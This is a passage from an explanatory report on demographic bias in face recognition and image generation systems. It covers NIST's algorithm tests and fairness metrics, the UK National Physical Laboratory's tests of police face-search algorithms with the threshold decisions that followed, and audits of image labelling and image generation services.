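Police investigators often use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50, and a person decides whether any of them is the suspect. Every search for someone outside the database therefore produces false candidates, so the FPIR is 100% for every demographic group. Any difference between groups in who is accused depends on which faces the system returns and on the person reviewing them. Grother and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

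### One threshold, two error rates

A single threshold can produce different error rates for two groups. Suppose an algorithm's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. Pairs of photographs of different people average 30 in group A and 35 in group B. Pairs of photographs of the same person average 90 in group A and 95 in group B.

| Threshold | False positives per 100,000 comparisons, A | False positives per 100,000 comparisons, B | False negatives, A | False negatives, B |
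|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3.2 | 23 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 75 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 6.7% | 2.3% |

At a threshold of 70, a five-point difference in the average score gives group B about seven times as many false positives as group A. Only the highest scores cross the threshold, so a small shift in the distribution changes their number a lot. Raising the threshold to 75 reduces false positives for both groups, but the ratio between them grows to about nine, and the algorithm now misses 6.7% of the true matches in group A.

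Setting the threshold at 70 for group A and 75 for group B would equalise both error rates. But NIST points out that a system usually can't change its threshold to suit the person in the photograph, so researchers who compare groups at separate thresholds are testing a setup that hardly anyone uses. Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies do something similar by comparing false negatives at a fixed false positive rate instead of a fixed threshold, which hides the gap in false positives. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, recommends one threshold for all groups. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) follows this recommendation and describes the results of separate thresholds as "overly optimistic".

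### The 2019 test

Developers who enter NIST's tests submit a compiled program, which NIST runs as a black box. They keep their code and training data secret and have a commercial reason to take part, because US agencies consult NIST before buying, according to *Reading the NIST Report on 1:1 Face Recognition* (2020). NIST therefore doesn't need fake accounts or face the legal risks that outside auditors do.

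For the 2019 study, NIST ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs and pictures taken at border crossings. A test of face matching has to be much larger than Gender Shades because false positives are rare. If one comparison in 100,000 produces a false positive, a tester needs millions of comparisons to measure the rate for each group. Pairing 10,000 photographs of different people yields about 50 million comparisons.

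The false positive rate also depends on which strangers the tester pairs. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm, in which pairs of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false positives as random pairs. A vendor that quotes a rate from random pairs will therefore make its product look much safer than it is against an impostor who resembles the victim. NIST normally pairs people of the same sex and similar age and ethnicity.

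Every photograph came with the person's age and sex. The mugshot records also included race, but the other collections had country of birth instead. NIST used country of birth as a proxy for race in those collections, so it chose people from 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

NIST tested prototype algorithms rather than the finished products that customers use. It did not test them on images from the internet or surveillance cameras, and it did not try to explain the gaps it found.

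### Large gaps in false positives, smaller gaps in false negatives

In one-to-one matching, false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. On the application portraits, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and were also raised for African Americans and Asians. With most algorithms, the false positive rate for women was two to five times the rate for men. Children and older people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

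False negative rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of 3, and which groups had the highest rates depended on the type of photograph. On the mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. On the border pictures, which officials take quickly and in worse conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Better photography could probably close much of this gap. It would reduce the gaps in false positives less, because NIST found large ones even on high-quality portraits.

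Most one-to-many algorithms also had uneven false positive rates across demographic groups. NIST singled out the higher rates for African American women, which it measured on 1.6 million FBI mugshots. But several developers, including Idemia, NEC and Toshiba, submitted one-to-many algorithms with differences in false positive rates too small for NIST to detect. One-to-many algorithms can avoid these differences more easily because they can use the whole database, whereas one-to-one algorithms have only two photographs.

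Grother and colleagues refused to average the results across algorithms. They compared doing so to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A buyer normally uses one algorithm and so needs the results for that algorithm.

### The algorithms developed in China

Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. This undermines the idea that East Asian faces are inherently harder to tell apart, or that something in the photographs caused the errors. NIST ran all the algorithms on the same images, so either problem would have affected every algorithm.

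Training data is a natural explanation, because developers in China probably trained on more East Asian faces. Patrick Grother, who led the study, called the results an "encouraging sign that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes". However, NIST never saw the training data and used the developer's location as a stand-in for it. Chinese developers may also have tested their algorithms mainly on East Asian customers and chosen the designs that worked best for those customers. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to train the same algorithm twice, changing only the mix of faces.

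Even if training data is the cause, the finding supports a narrower claim than Grother's. Training an algorithm mostly on East Asian faces instead of white faces changes the mix of the data but doesn't necessarily make the data more diverse. The change might only move the errors to another group.

### Do the best algorithms settle the matter?

Both sides of the debate that followed accepted NIST's data. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties site, called the researchers rigorous, and the technology think tank ITIF used their figures to defend the industry. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) argues that journalists had judged the technology by weak algorithms that nobody should buy. NIST let anyone submit an algorithm, and some had false negative rates as high as 99%.

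ITIF looked instead at 17 of the most accurate one-to-one algorithms. At thresholds that gave white men one false positive per 10,000 comparisons, more than half gave Black men, Asian men and white women three or fewer per 10,000. ITIF also argued that ratios exaggerate small differences. One algorithm from the company Camvi had a false positive rate 13 times higher for American Indian women than for white men, but that rate was barely more than one in 10,000. ITIF estimated that a leading search algorithm would have produced 13 false positives in the 25,102 searches that San Diego's police and other agencies ran in 2018, assuming half the people searched for were not in the database.

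SIA (2020), a security industry trade association, said that key US government programmes already used the most accurate technologies, and that these had "undetectable" differences between demographic groups. NIST had used that word only for false positives in some one-to-many algorithms, so the association's claim was too broad.

ITIF was right that a ratio needs an absolute rate beside it. But a tiny rate per comparison can become a large one in a search. If a search consists of N independent comparisons, each with a false positive rate f, the chance of at least one false positive is

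1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If a database contained 1,000 American Indian women, Camvi's false match rate of about one in 10,000 for that group would mean that a search for an American Indian woman who is not in the database returned a false match about 9.5% of the time. Camvi's rate for white men is one-thirteenth as high, so with 1,000 white men in the database, a search for a white man who is not in it would return a false match about 0.8% of the time. An operator would normally set a stricter threshold for searches, which would lower both percentages but might not narrow the ratio between them. The formula also doesn't apply to every algorithm. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that some search algorithms do more than run a series of one-to-one comparisons.

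The San Diego estimate of 13 errors is less informative than it looks because it follows directly from ITIF's assumption that the threshold would allow one false positive per 1,000 searches. ITIF also assumed that the police photographs were as good as NIST's. The total also doesn't show which groups the 13 people would have come from. In ITIF's own figures, several leading algorithms had false positive rates of up to 0.003% for Black or Asian women when the rate for white men was 0.001%.

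Buyers don't have to choose one of the best algorithms or use it well. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. The Federal Trade Commission found that the system had produced thousands of false matches, with higher rates in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. In 2023 the commission banned the company from using the technology for five years. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US after false matches, mostly of Black people.

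These cases show that results for the best algorithms on good portraits are weak evidence of how much harm a system does in use. Grother and colleagues advise owners to measure their algorithm's accuracy on their own images. The cases don't show how much of the harm the algorithms caused. Rite Aid used poor photographs, barely trained its staff and put the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail, on the basis of a grainy picture of a partly hidden face, without corroborating evidence.

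### Results up to late 2026

NIST now calls the programme FRTE and publishes demographic results for both one-to-one and one-to-many matching. Its one-to-many test searches a database of about 350,000 people for men and women born in four regions. In an example from NIST, updated in December 2025, the false positive identification rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women as for Eastern European women.

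Part of the difference comes from the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. A larger group offers more chances of a false match. If false positives come mainly from the searched person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, adjusting for group size would change the ratios to roughly 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women. On this rough estimate, the algorithm was about equally bad at telling women in either group apart, which isn't apparent from the raw rates. NIST warns that the rates don't carry over to other databases.

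By August 2026, the leading one-to-one algorithms were so close in accuracy that vendors were competing more on demographic performance and difficult images, according to an article on the trade news site Biometric Update (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*). The order of the leaders changed in the September results, but demographic disparities persisted (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). In October, NIST began requiring new entrants to its one-to-many test to reach a minimum one-to-one accuracy first (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). This requirement partly addresses ITIF's complaint about weak entries.

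Demographic gaps also persist in independent tests. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (November 2026) reports that one system's false positive rate on real photographs was 8.7 times higher for Indian faces, the worst-served group, than for white faces. The rate for women was 2.5 times the rate for men. For seven open systems, the ratio between the highest and lowest group rates was about 3. Some of NIST's ratios may be larger because of stricter thresholds, which can increase the ratio for the same algorithm.

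### When fairness metrics disagree

With eight or more groups and two kinds of error to compare, buyers want one number that shows which system is fairest. Researchers have proposed many such metrics, and they can rank the same systems differently. In this invented example, a lower value is better on every row.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| False positives per 100,000 comparisons, group 1 | 1 | 2 |
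| Group 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Group 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 10 | 5 |
| Highest rate divided by geometric mean | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The geometric mean of four rates is the fourth root of their product. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is here the average difference between pairs of groups divided by twice the average rate. The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest favours Y, but the other two metrics favour X because three of its four groups have equally high error rates. Most buyers would still prefer Y, which makes far fewer errors for groups 2 and 3, the same number for group 4 and only one more per 100,000 for group 1. ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires testers to report both metrics that favour X.

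A fairness metric can also barely reflect the larger disparity. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) applied several metrics to NIST's 2019 results for 126 algorithms. One of them, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, starts at 1 for a perfectly fair system and subtracts a weighted average of the largest differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. In one set of results, false positive rates ran from 0.001% to 0.05%, a factor of 50, and false negative rates from 1.29% to 6.54%, a factor of 5. With equal weights, the score is about 0.97, and the fifty-fold disparity in false positives accounts for less than 1% of the amount subtracted.

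Howard and colleagues proposed a metric based on the Gini coefficient instead, but warned that a tester can manipulate it by choosing the groups. If three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, the coefficient is 0.25, but merging the first two groups lowers it to 0. Their results also suggest that the most accurate algorithm may not be the fairest. The one-to-one algorithm with the lowest overall false negative rate, 0.22%, scored 0.54 on their metric, where 0 is best, while another with a rate of 0.38% scored 0.37.

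Two studies from 2026 argue more broadly against relying on one metric. The testing company Fime and its academic partners compared 19 metrics under varied conditions. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* explains that the right metric depends on the type of bias being assessed, and Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, concludes that no single metric is reliable. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, reports similar disagreement. This evidence is weaker because Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names rather than by demographic traits, and because accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the four groups in the same order in the paper's only full set of group results.

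A buyer can avoid depending on any one metric by reading the error rates for each group, which NIST publishes alongside its summary measures.

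## The UK police face search, tested while in use

NIST tests algorithms but doesn't examine how police forces use them. The UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), tested a face search that police were already using. At one match threshold, the system returned a false match in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, compared with 0.1% for white women. Police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then lowered it a month later because the system was producing fewer leads.

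### A search tool already in wide use

UK police forces share records through the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV or a phone, can have it searched against these records. The software lists the most similar faces, and an operator checks them before passing any match to investigators. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live cameras that scan passers-by. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that police ran more than 250,000 retrospective searches in 2024.

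Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the custody images police search include large numbers of people who were never charged with a crime. Any of these people could come up as a false match.

Police forces have had face search since 2014, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an article by Liberty Investigates, the journalism arm of the human rights organisation Liberty. The system got a new algorithm in 2021. The Home Office, the ministry that provides the system, tested it in 2022 and found that it produced seven times as many correct matches as before. The ministry also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

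The Home Office later commissioned NPL to measure those gaps. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament that the aim was to let forces check they were meeting their legal equality duty, specifically on reducing bias (Jones, 2025, *Police*).

### Searching for 401 people

The algorithm came from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how the laboratory tested it with photographs of 401 people. The Metropolitan Police had recruited them in 2022 from acting agencies and the police cadets. The participants had agreed to let their pictures be used for such tests and stated their own ethnicity and gender. The photographs included formal mugshot-style pictures, less formal ones taken indoors and outdoors, and selfies.

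NPL added one mugshot-style picture of each person to about 180,000 real custody photographs. It balanced this database so that each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men) accounted for about 30,000 images. In 3,513 searches, the person's own mugshot was in the database, so the software should have found it. In another 3,914, NPL left that mugshot out, so any match was false.

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so it was almost perfect at finding people from every demographic group. Gaps between the groups appeared once NPL applied a threshold.

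| Group | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.85 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 98.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
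| Everyone | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Nearly all the false positives for Black people came from searches for women. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false positives, but the algorithm found only 91.9% of the people in the database. It found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. Black men had the lowest rate, at 83%, even though they had very few false positives at 0.8. The stricter threshold therefore removed the disparity in false positives but created a disparity in missed matches, which affected different people.

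### How precise the figures are

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a March letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to the home secretary, repeated Liberty's point that at certain settings a false positive was 100 times more likely for Asian faces than for white ones. This is the ratio of 4.0% to 0.04%, but 0.04% of the roughly 1,600 searches for white people is only about one false positive, and two more would have cut the ratio to about 33. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its exact size. NPL calculates that a difference this large between ethnic groups would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

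The figure for Black women is also imprecise because it comes from only 60 people. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 15%. NPL's standard error is about twice what the formula for independent searches would give, presumably because errors tended to recur across pictures of the same woman.

The ratio also depends on the threshold. At 0.7, the FPIR was 43.7% for Asian people and 11.6% for white people, a ratio of less than 4, although false matches were far more common for both groups.

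These rates do not measure how often real police searches go wrong. The test photographs were sharp and high-resolution, but CCTV stills are often neither. The Police National Database also holds about 90 times as many facial records as the test database, which makes false matches more likely.

### Who comes up as a false match

A false match in a retrospective search harms somebody in the database who resembles the suspect. Most people who are falsely matched belong to the same demographic group as the suspect, so the harm to each group depends partly on whom police search for. NPL estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.7, assuming that suspects have the same mix of ethnicity and gender as the people police arrest.

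| Group | Share of searches | Share of false top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |

NPL concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. The mix certainly matters a lot, since Black women made up 37% of the false top matches when NPL gave all six groups equal weight, compared with 9% here. But the algorithm's bias still affects the results, because that 9% comes from only about 1% of the searches. Asian men's share of the false matches is nearly four times their share of the searches, while white men's share of the false matches is less than half their share of the searches. The balanced test database probably exaggerates these differences, since the real one presumably contains far fewer Black women than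 white men.

### What NPL counts as equitable

NPL considers a system equitable if it meets any one of three conditions:

- error rates don't differ between groups;
- the differences are not statistically significant;
- the differences have no real consequence for the people affected.

Relying on statistical significance is risky because an algorithm can pass more easily when fewer people are tested. At a threshold of 0.85, the algorithm returned false matches in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for white people. NPL judged the variation at that threshold too small to be statistically significant. But the test included so few Black women that it could easily have missed a real difference. A developer who wants to show that two groups get similar results should decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable, then test enough people to rule out a larger one.

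NPL gave no overall verdict on whether the Cognitec algorithm was equitable. It also did not test the officers who review the results, so its figures don't show how many false matches the officers would catch.

### The threshold goes up, then down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. They raised the threshold for a possible match, and the share of searches that returned one fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and a month later the chiefs lowered the threshold again. Liberty Investigates made the reversal public in December 2025.

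The police had two main arguments for the lower threshold. The first was that they were losing leads. A search with no result can't help solve a crime, and *Police use of facial recognition*, a government guide, says the technology also helps police find missing people and identify the dead. The second was that people review the results. If an officer checks every match properly, a false one should take up some staff time but not lead to an arrest. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says police are confident that their training and procedures protect the public from the bias. The police reissued their guidance to remind officers of these checks.

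The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, acknowledged the new measures but said the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards in place". Human review is hard because the software selects faces that look like the suspect, so a reviewer has to tell apart two people whom the algorithm has scored as similar.

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because it includes both correct and false matches. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false positives and lowered the share of people correctly found by only 1.6 percentage points. The police probably lost a larger share of correct matches in real searches, since correct matches tend to score lower when the picture is poor. They could have measured this loss by investigating a sample of the matches that the higher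 threshold removed and counting how many were the right person.

### Publication and the regulator's response

Home Office ministers first heard about the bias in October 2024, and the final report was ready in April 2025, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office published the report in December 2025, 14 months after ministers heard about the bias, and opened a public consultation on new laws for police face recognition the same day.

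The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had not known about the bias either. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had learned of it only the week before. She called this "disappointing", given how regularly the ICO dealt with the Home Office and the police. Because of the delay, neither the regulator nor outside researchers could question the decision to lower the threshold when police chiefs made it.

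The ICO was already auditing police use of face recognition. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says its auditors examined retrospective searches at Leicestershire Police and found both good practice and things to improve. In August 2026 the ICO reported on five forces. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, writes that compliance was weaker for retrospective searches than for live ones. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* lists the improvements the ICO wanted, including better training and records, limits on how long forces keep images, and checks for accuracy and bias.

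### The replacement, tested first

By then the Home Office had bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. This time the National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm before police began using it, running the same searches on the same photographs (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm*, 2025).

On Idemia's scale, the lowest score for two pictures of the same person was 3,981, and the highest for pictures of different people was 3,051. With any threshold between those scores, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and returned no false matches, so there was no difference between demographic groups. NPL judged the algorithm equitable in that range.

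A perfect result on 401 people does not rule out errors. As a rule of thumb, if a test finds no errors in n independent tries, a true error rate of up to about 3/n remains plausible. For the roughly 590 searches for Black women, that is about 0.5%, and the real uncertainty is larger because those searches involved only 60 women. NPL also found the ideal range from this test's scores. Worse photographs would lower the scores of correct matches, and a bigger database would tend to raise the highest false score, so the gap between them could disappear in real use.

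The settings outside the ideal range show how the algorithm might behave if that happened. This table compares the two algorithms at thresholds where their overall false positive rates were similar.

| Group | FPIR, Cognitec at 0.8 | FPIR, Idemia at 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
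| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% |

Idemia's false positives were spread much more evenly. Black women still had the highest rate, but NPL found no statistically significant difference between groups at this setting. Similarly, NIST found in 2019 that an Idemia search algorithm's differences in false positives were too small to detect. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, the algorithm missed some groups more often than others. It found 95.3% of the Black men who were in the database and 90.2% of the Black women, a statistically significant difference.

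The threshold therefore matters for the new algorithm too. Jones told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that NPL had shown the algorithm "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias". The committee asked whether police had to use those settings or could choose others. If they can choose others, a successful test protects the public much less, because a force short of leads could lower the threshold, as police chiefs did in 2024.

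### What inspectors found

After NPL's results came out, the government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective searches, including whether the bias had affected anyone. In 2025 the inspectorate had already urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the available databases before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update.

HMICFRS's findings, published in November 2026, undercut the argument that human review would catch the errors. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors as finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily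 on the results and took inappropriate action. Officers had also submitted pictures that were blurred or contained several faces, which made the searches less reliable.

The inspectors said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Bot Mutiny describes a risk of wrongful arrest but doesn't report how many people the bias has harmed. The Joint Committee on Human Rights cited the arrest of an Asian man over a burglary 100 miles away, which the Guardian reported in February 2026, and asked the Home Office how many such mistakes there had been. A single case doesn't establish whether the algorithm's bias caused the arrest, since false matches also happen to white people. A count of wrongful arrests by ethnicity, alongside the number of searches, would be much more informative.

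Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch called the inspectors' finding that officers treated matches as evidence "alarming". She said police were not logging their searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police were committed to using the technology responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities".

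The inspectors also wanted a clearer law, because no comprehensive statute governs the technology. A week earlier, the Home Office had promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The department's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog will have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards, but the government has yet to pass the law that would create it.

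### Is the old algorithm still running?

Police were probably still using the Cognitec algorithm in early 2026, but it is unclear whether they have since replaced it. Liberty Investigates reported in December 2025 that the Home Office expected the new algorithm to become operational in 2026. In February, Jones said forces would pilot it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights inferred that forces outside the pilot still used the old one, and in March asked the home secretary to confirm this and say when all forces would switch.

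The inspectors' remarks about bias in November are consistent with the old algorithm still being in use, but they may describe searches from before a switch. Their figures suggest that police had not gone back to the strict threshold of 2024. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% that police saw at the strict threshold, though the two figures may not cover the same searches.

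## Image services that label and generate people

A request to label or generate a picture seldom has a single right answer, unlike a face search, which either finds the right person or doesn't. Auditors therefore look for patterns across many images, and they disagree about what pattern a fair service would produce.

### Labels for members of Congress

An image labelling service takes a photograph and returns words for what it shows, such as "suit" or "flag". In *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues sent official portraits of members of the US Congress to services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The portraits make a good test because everyone in them has the same job and wears business clothes, usually in front of a plain background. Large differences between the labels for women and men are therefore unlikely to come from the pictures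 themselves.

Google's service returned an average of 5.3 labels about physical traits for a woman and 1.8 for a man, but 3 labels about occupation for a woman and 4.7 for a man. It applied "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and almost none of the men, although the women were only about 10% more likely to have visible hair. Amazon's service labelled some congresswomen "girl" or "kid", though everyone in the set was at least 34.

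An accuracy test would have missed most of this bias. Schwemmer and colleagues paid people to check Google's labels on 9,250 images that the politicians had tweeted, and the checkers usually agreed with the labels. But a service returns only a small share of the labels that are true of a photograph, so its selection can be biased even when each label is correct. Google's service also recognised women less often than men, identifying 75.5% of the women and 85.8% of the men in the portraits. In the tweeted images, it recognised 25.8% of the women and 45.3% of the men whom the checkers saw.

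These biases can mislead anyone who uses the labels as data. Google's service applied the label "girl" to about 5% of the images that congresswomen tweeted and 1.5% of those that congressmen tweeted. Some of the "girls" may be the congresswomen themselves, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that congresswomen post more pictures of girls. Google had removed gender identification from the service by the time the study appeared, but that change does not address labels such as "hairstyle".

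### How to audit an image generator

An audit of an image generator usually has four steps:

1. Write prompts that name no gender or race, such as "a person" or "a nurse".
2. Send each prompt many times, because the service returns a different picture each time.
3. Classify the people in the pictures by apparent gender, race or skin tone, usually with another AI system.
4. Compare the results with a reference distribution, such as census figures.

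More images per prompt make the result more precise. If half of the images show women, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 percentage points on either side with 100 images, 5 points with 400 and 3 points with 1,000. But extra images from one prompt don't show how the service responds to different wording, so an audit also needs several prompts.

Auditors often summarise the comparison as a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Suppose the reference is 60% white, 20% Black and 20% Asian, and the images are 90% white, 5% Black and 5% Asian. The differences are 30, 15 and 15 points, so the distance is 0.30. To match the reference, 30% of the images would have to show someone from a different group.

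### Errors in the classifying step

Labelling thousands of images by hand is slow, so most auditors use a classifier, and its mistakes change the measured shares. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, set out how. If a share p of the images show women, and the classifier is right about a share a of the women and a share b of the men, the measured share of women will on average be

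pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Errors in classifying gender can greatly distort an audit of an image generator. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested DeepFace, a free face analysis program, on portraits from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. DeepFace classified 99.6% of the men correctly but only 51.1% of the women. If 1,000 such portraits showed 500 women and 500 men, DeepFace would label about 256 of the women and 2 of the men as female, so an auditor would report 26% women instead of 50%. With FairFace, another classifier in the same study, the auditor would report 49%.

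An auditor who knows the classifier's error rates can run the formula backwards to estimate the true share, but the rates have to come from similar images because accuracy varies between generators. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that, on faces from two newer generators, DeepFace was 93% accurate on gender and 88% on race, while FairFace was over 99% accurate on gender and about 96% on race. Even small errors matter when an auditor compares similar systems. Teo and colleagues tested a classifier that was about 97% accurate, but its estimate of one generator's gender split was off by 5%, more than some of the improvements earlier papers reported.

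### Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5

For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as they stood in January 2026. Balestri sent each of four prompts to each service 400 times through an API, which produced 3,200 images. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". DeepFace then classified the gender and race of each face.

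Measuring skin tone took more work, because generated pictures often have warm, cinematic lighting that changes the colour of skin. Balestri's software first adjusted the contrast and corrected the colour balance, using the brightest parts of the background as a guide to the lighting. It then located the skin on the face, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. It sorted the skin pixels into four clusters by colour, averaged the largest clusters and matched the result to the nearest tone on several scales, including the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

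| Prompt | Women, GPT | Women, Gemini | Average Monk tone, GPT | Average Monk tone, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 0.8% | 86.5% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| a person | 36.2% | 99.0% | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| an individual | 8.0% | 89.8% | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| someone | 72.5% | 99.5% | 3.42 | 4.49 |
| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% | | |

The two services had opposite gender skews, which partly cancel out in the combined figure of 61.5% women. GPT's results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It almost never showed women for "a human being" but showed more women than men for "someone", so an auditor who tried only one of these prompts would have reached a different conclusion depending on which they chose.

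DeepFace classified 95.9% of the people generated by Gemini and 96.9% of those generated by GPT as white. It classified 38 of GPT's 1,600 generated people as Black and none of Gemini's.

DeepFace's errors make the gender result for GPT less certain. If DeepFace made the same errors here as on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the true share of women in GPT's images would be about 57%. It was probably more accurate here, because with those error rates it could not label more than about 51% of any set of images female, and it labelled 93.7% of Gemini's female. At the 93% accuracy measured on newer generators, GPT's true share would be between 18% and 34%, depending on which gender the errors affected. The male skew is therefore probably real. Having people label a few hundred of the images would check this more directly.

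Gemini's race and skin tone results are also not fully consistent. Its average tone for "a person" was near the middle of the Monk scale, which is surprising if nearly everyone in its pictures is white. Balestri points out that the women often wear blush and other warm-toned make-up, which makes the measured tone darker. DeepFace may also have classified some people as white whom a human would not. GPT's results are more consistent, since at least 89% of its images for every prompt fell into the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types.

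### A skew that appears only in Chinese

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men*, tested eight publicly available image generators, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They generated 1,000 faces per model for a neutral prompt and for each of six emotions, 56,000 in total, and classified them with FairFace.

With the neutral prompt in English, 46.2% of the faces from Kolors, one of the Chinese models, were women. With a Chinese prompt that also left gender unspecified, the share fell to 0.3%. An English-only audit would have rated Kolors as one of the two most balanced models on gender. The other three Chinese models showed no such drop. Wei and colleagues suggest that pictures with Chinese captions in the training data may mostly show men when the caption refers to an unspecified person, or that the developers may have balanced output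 only for English prompts. Outsiders would need details of the training to tell which explanation is right.

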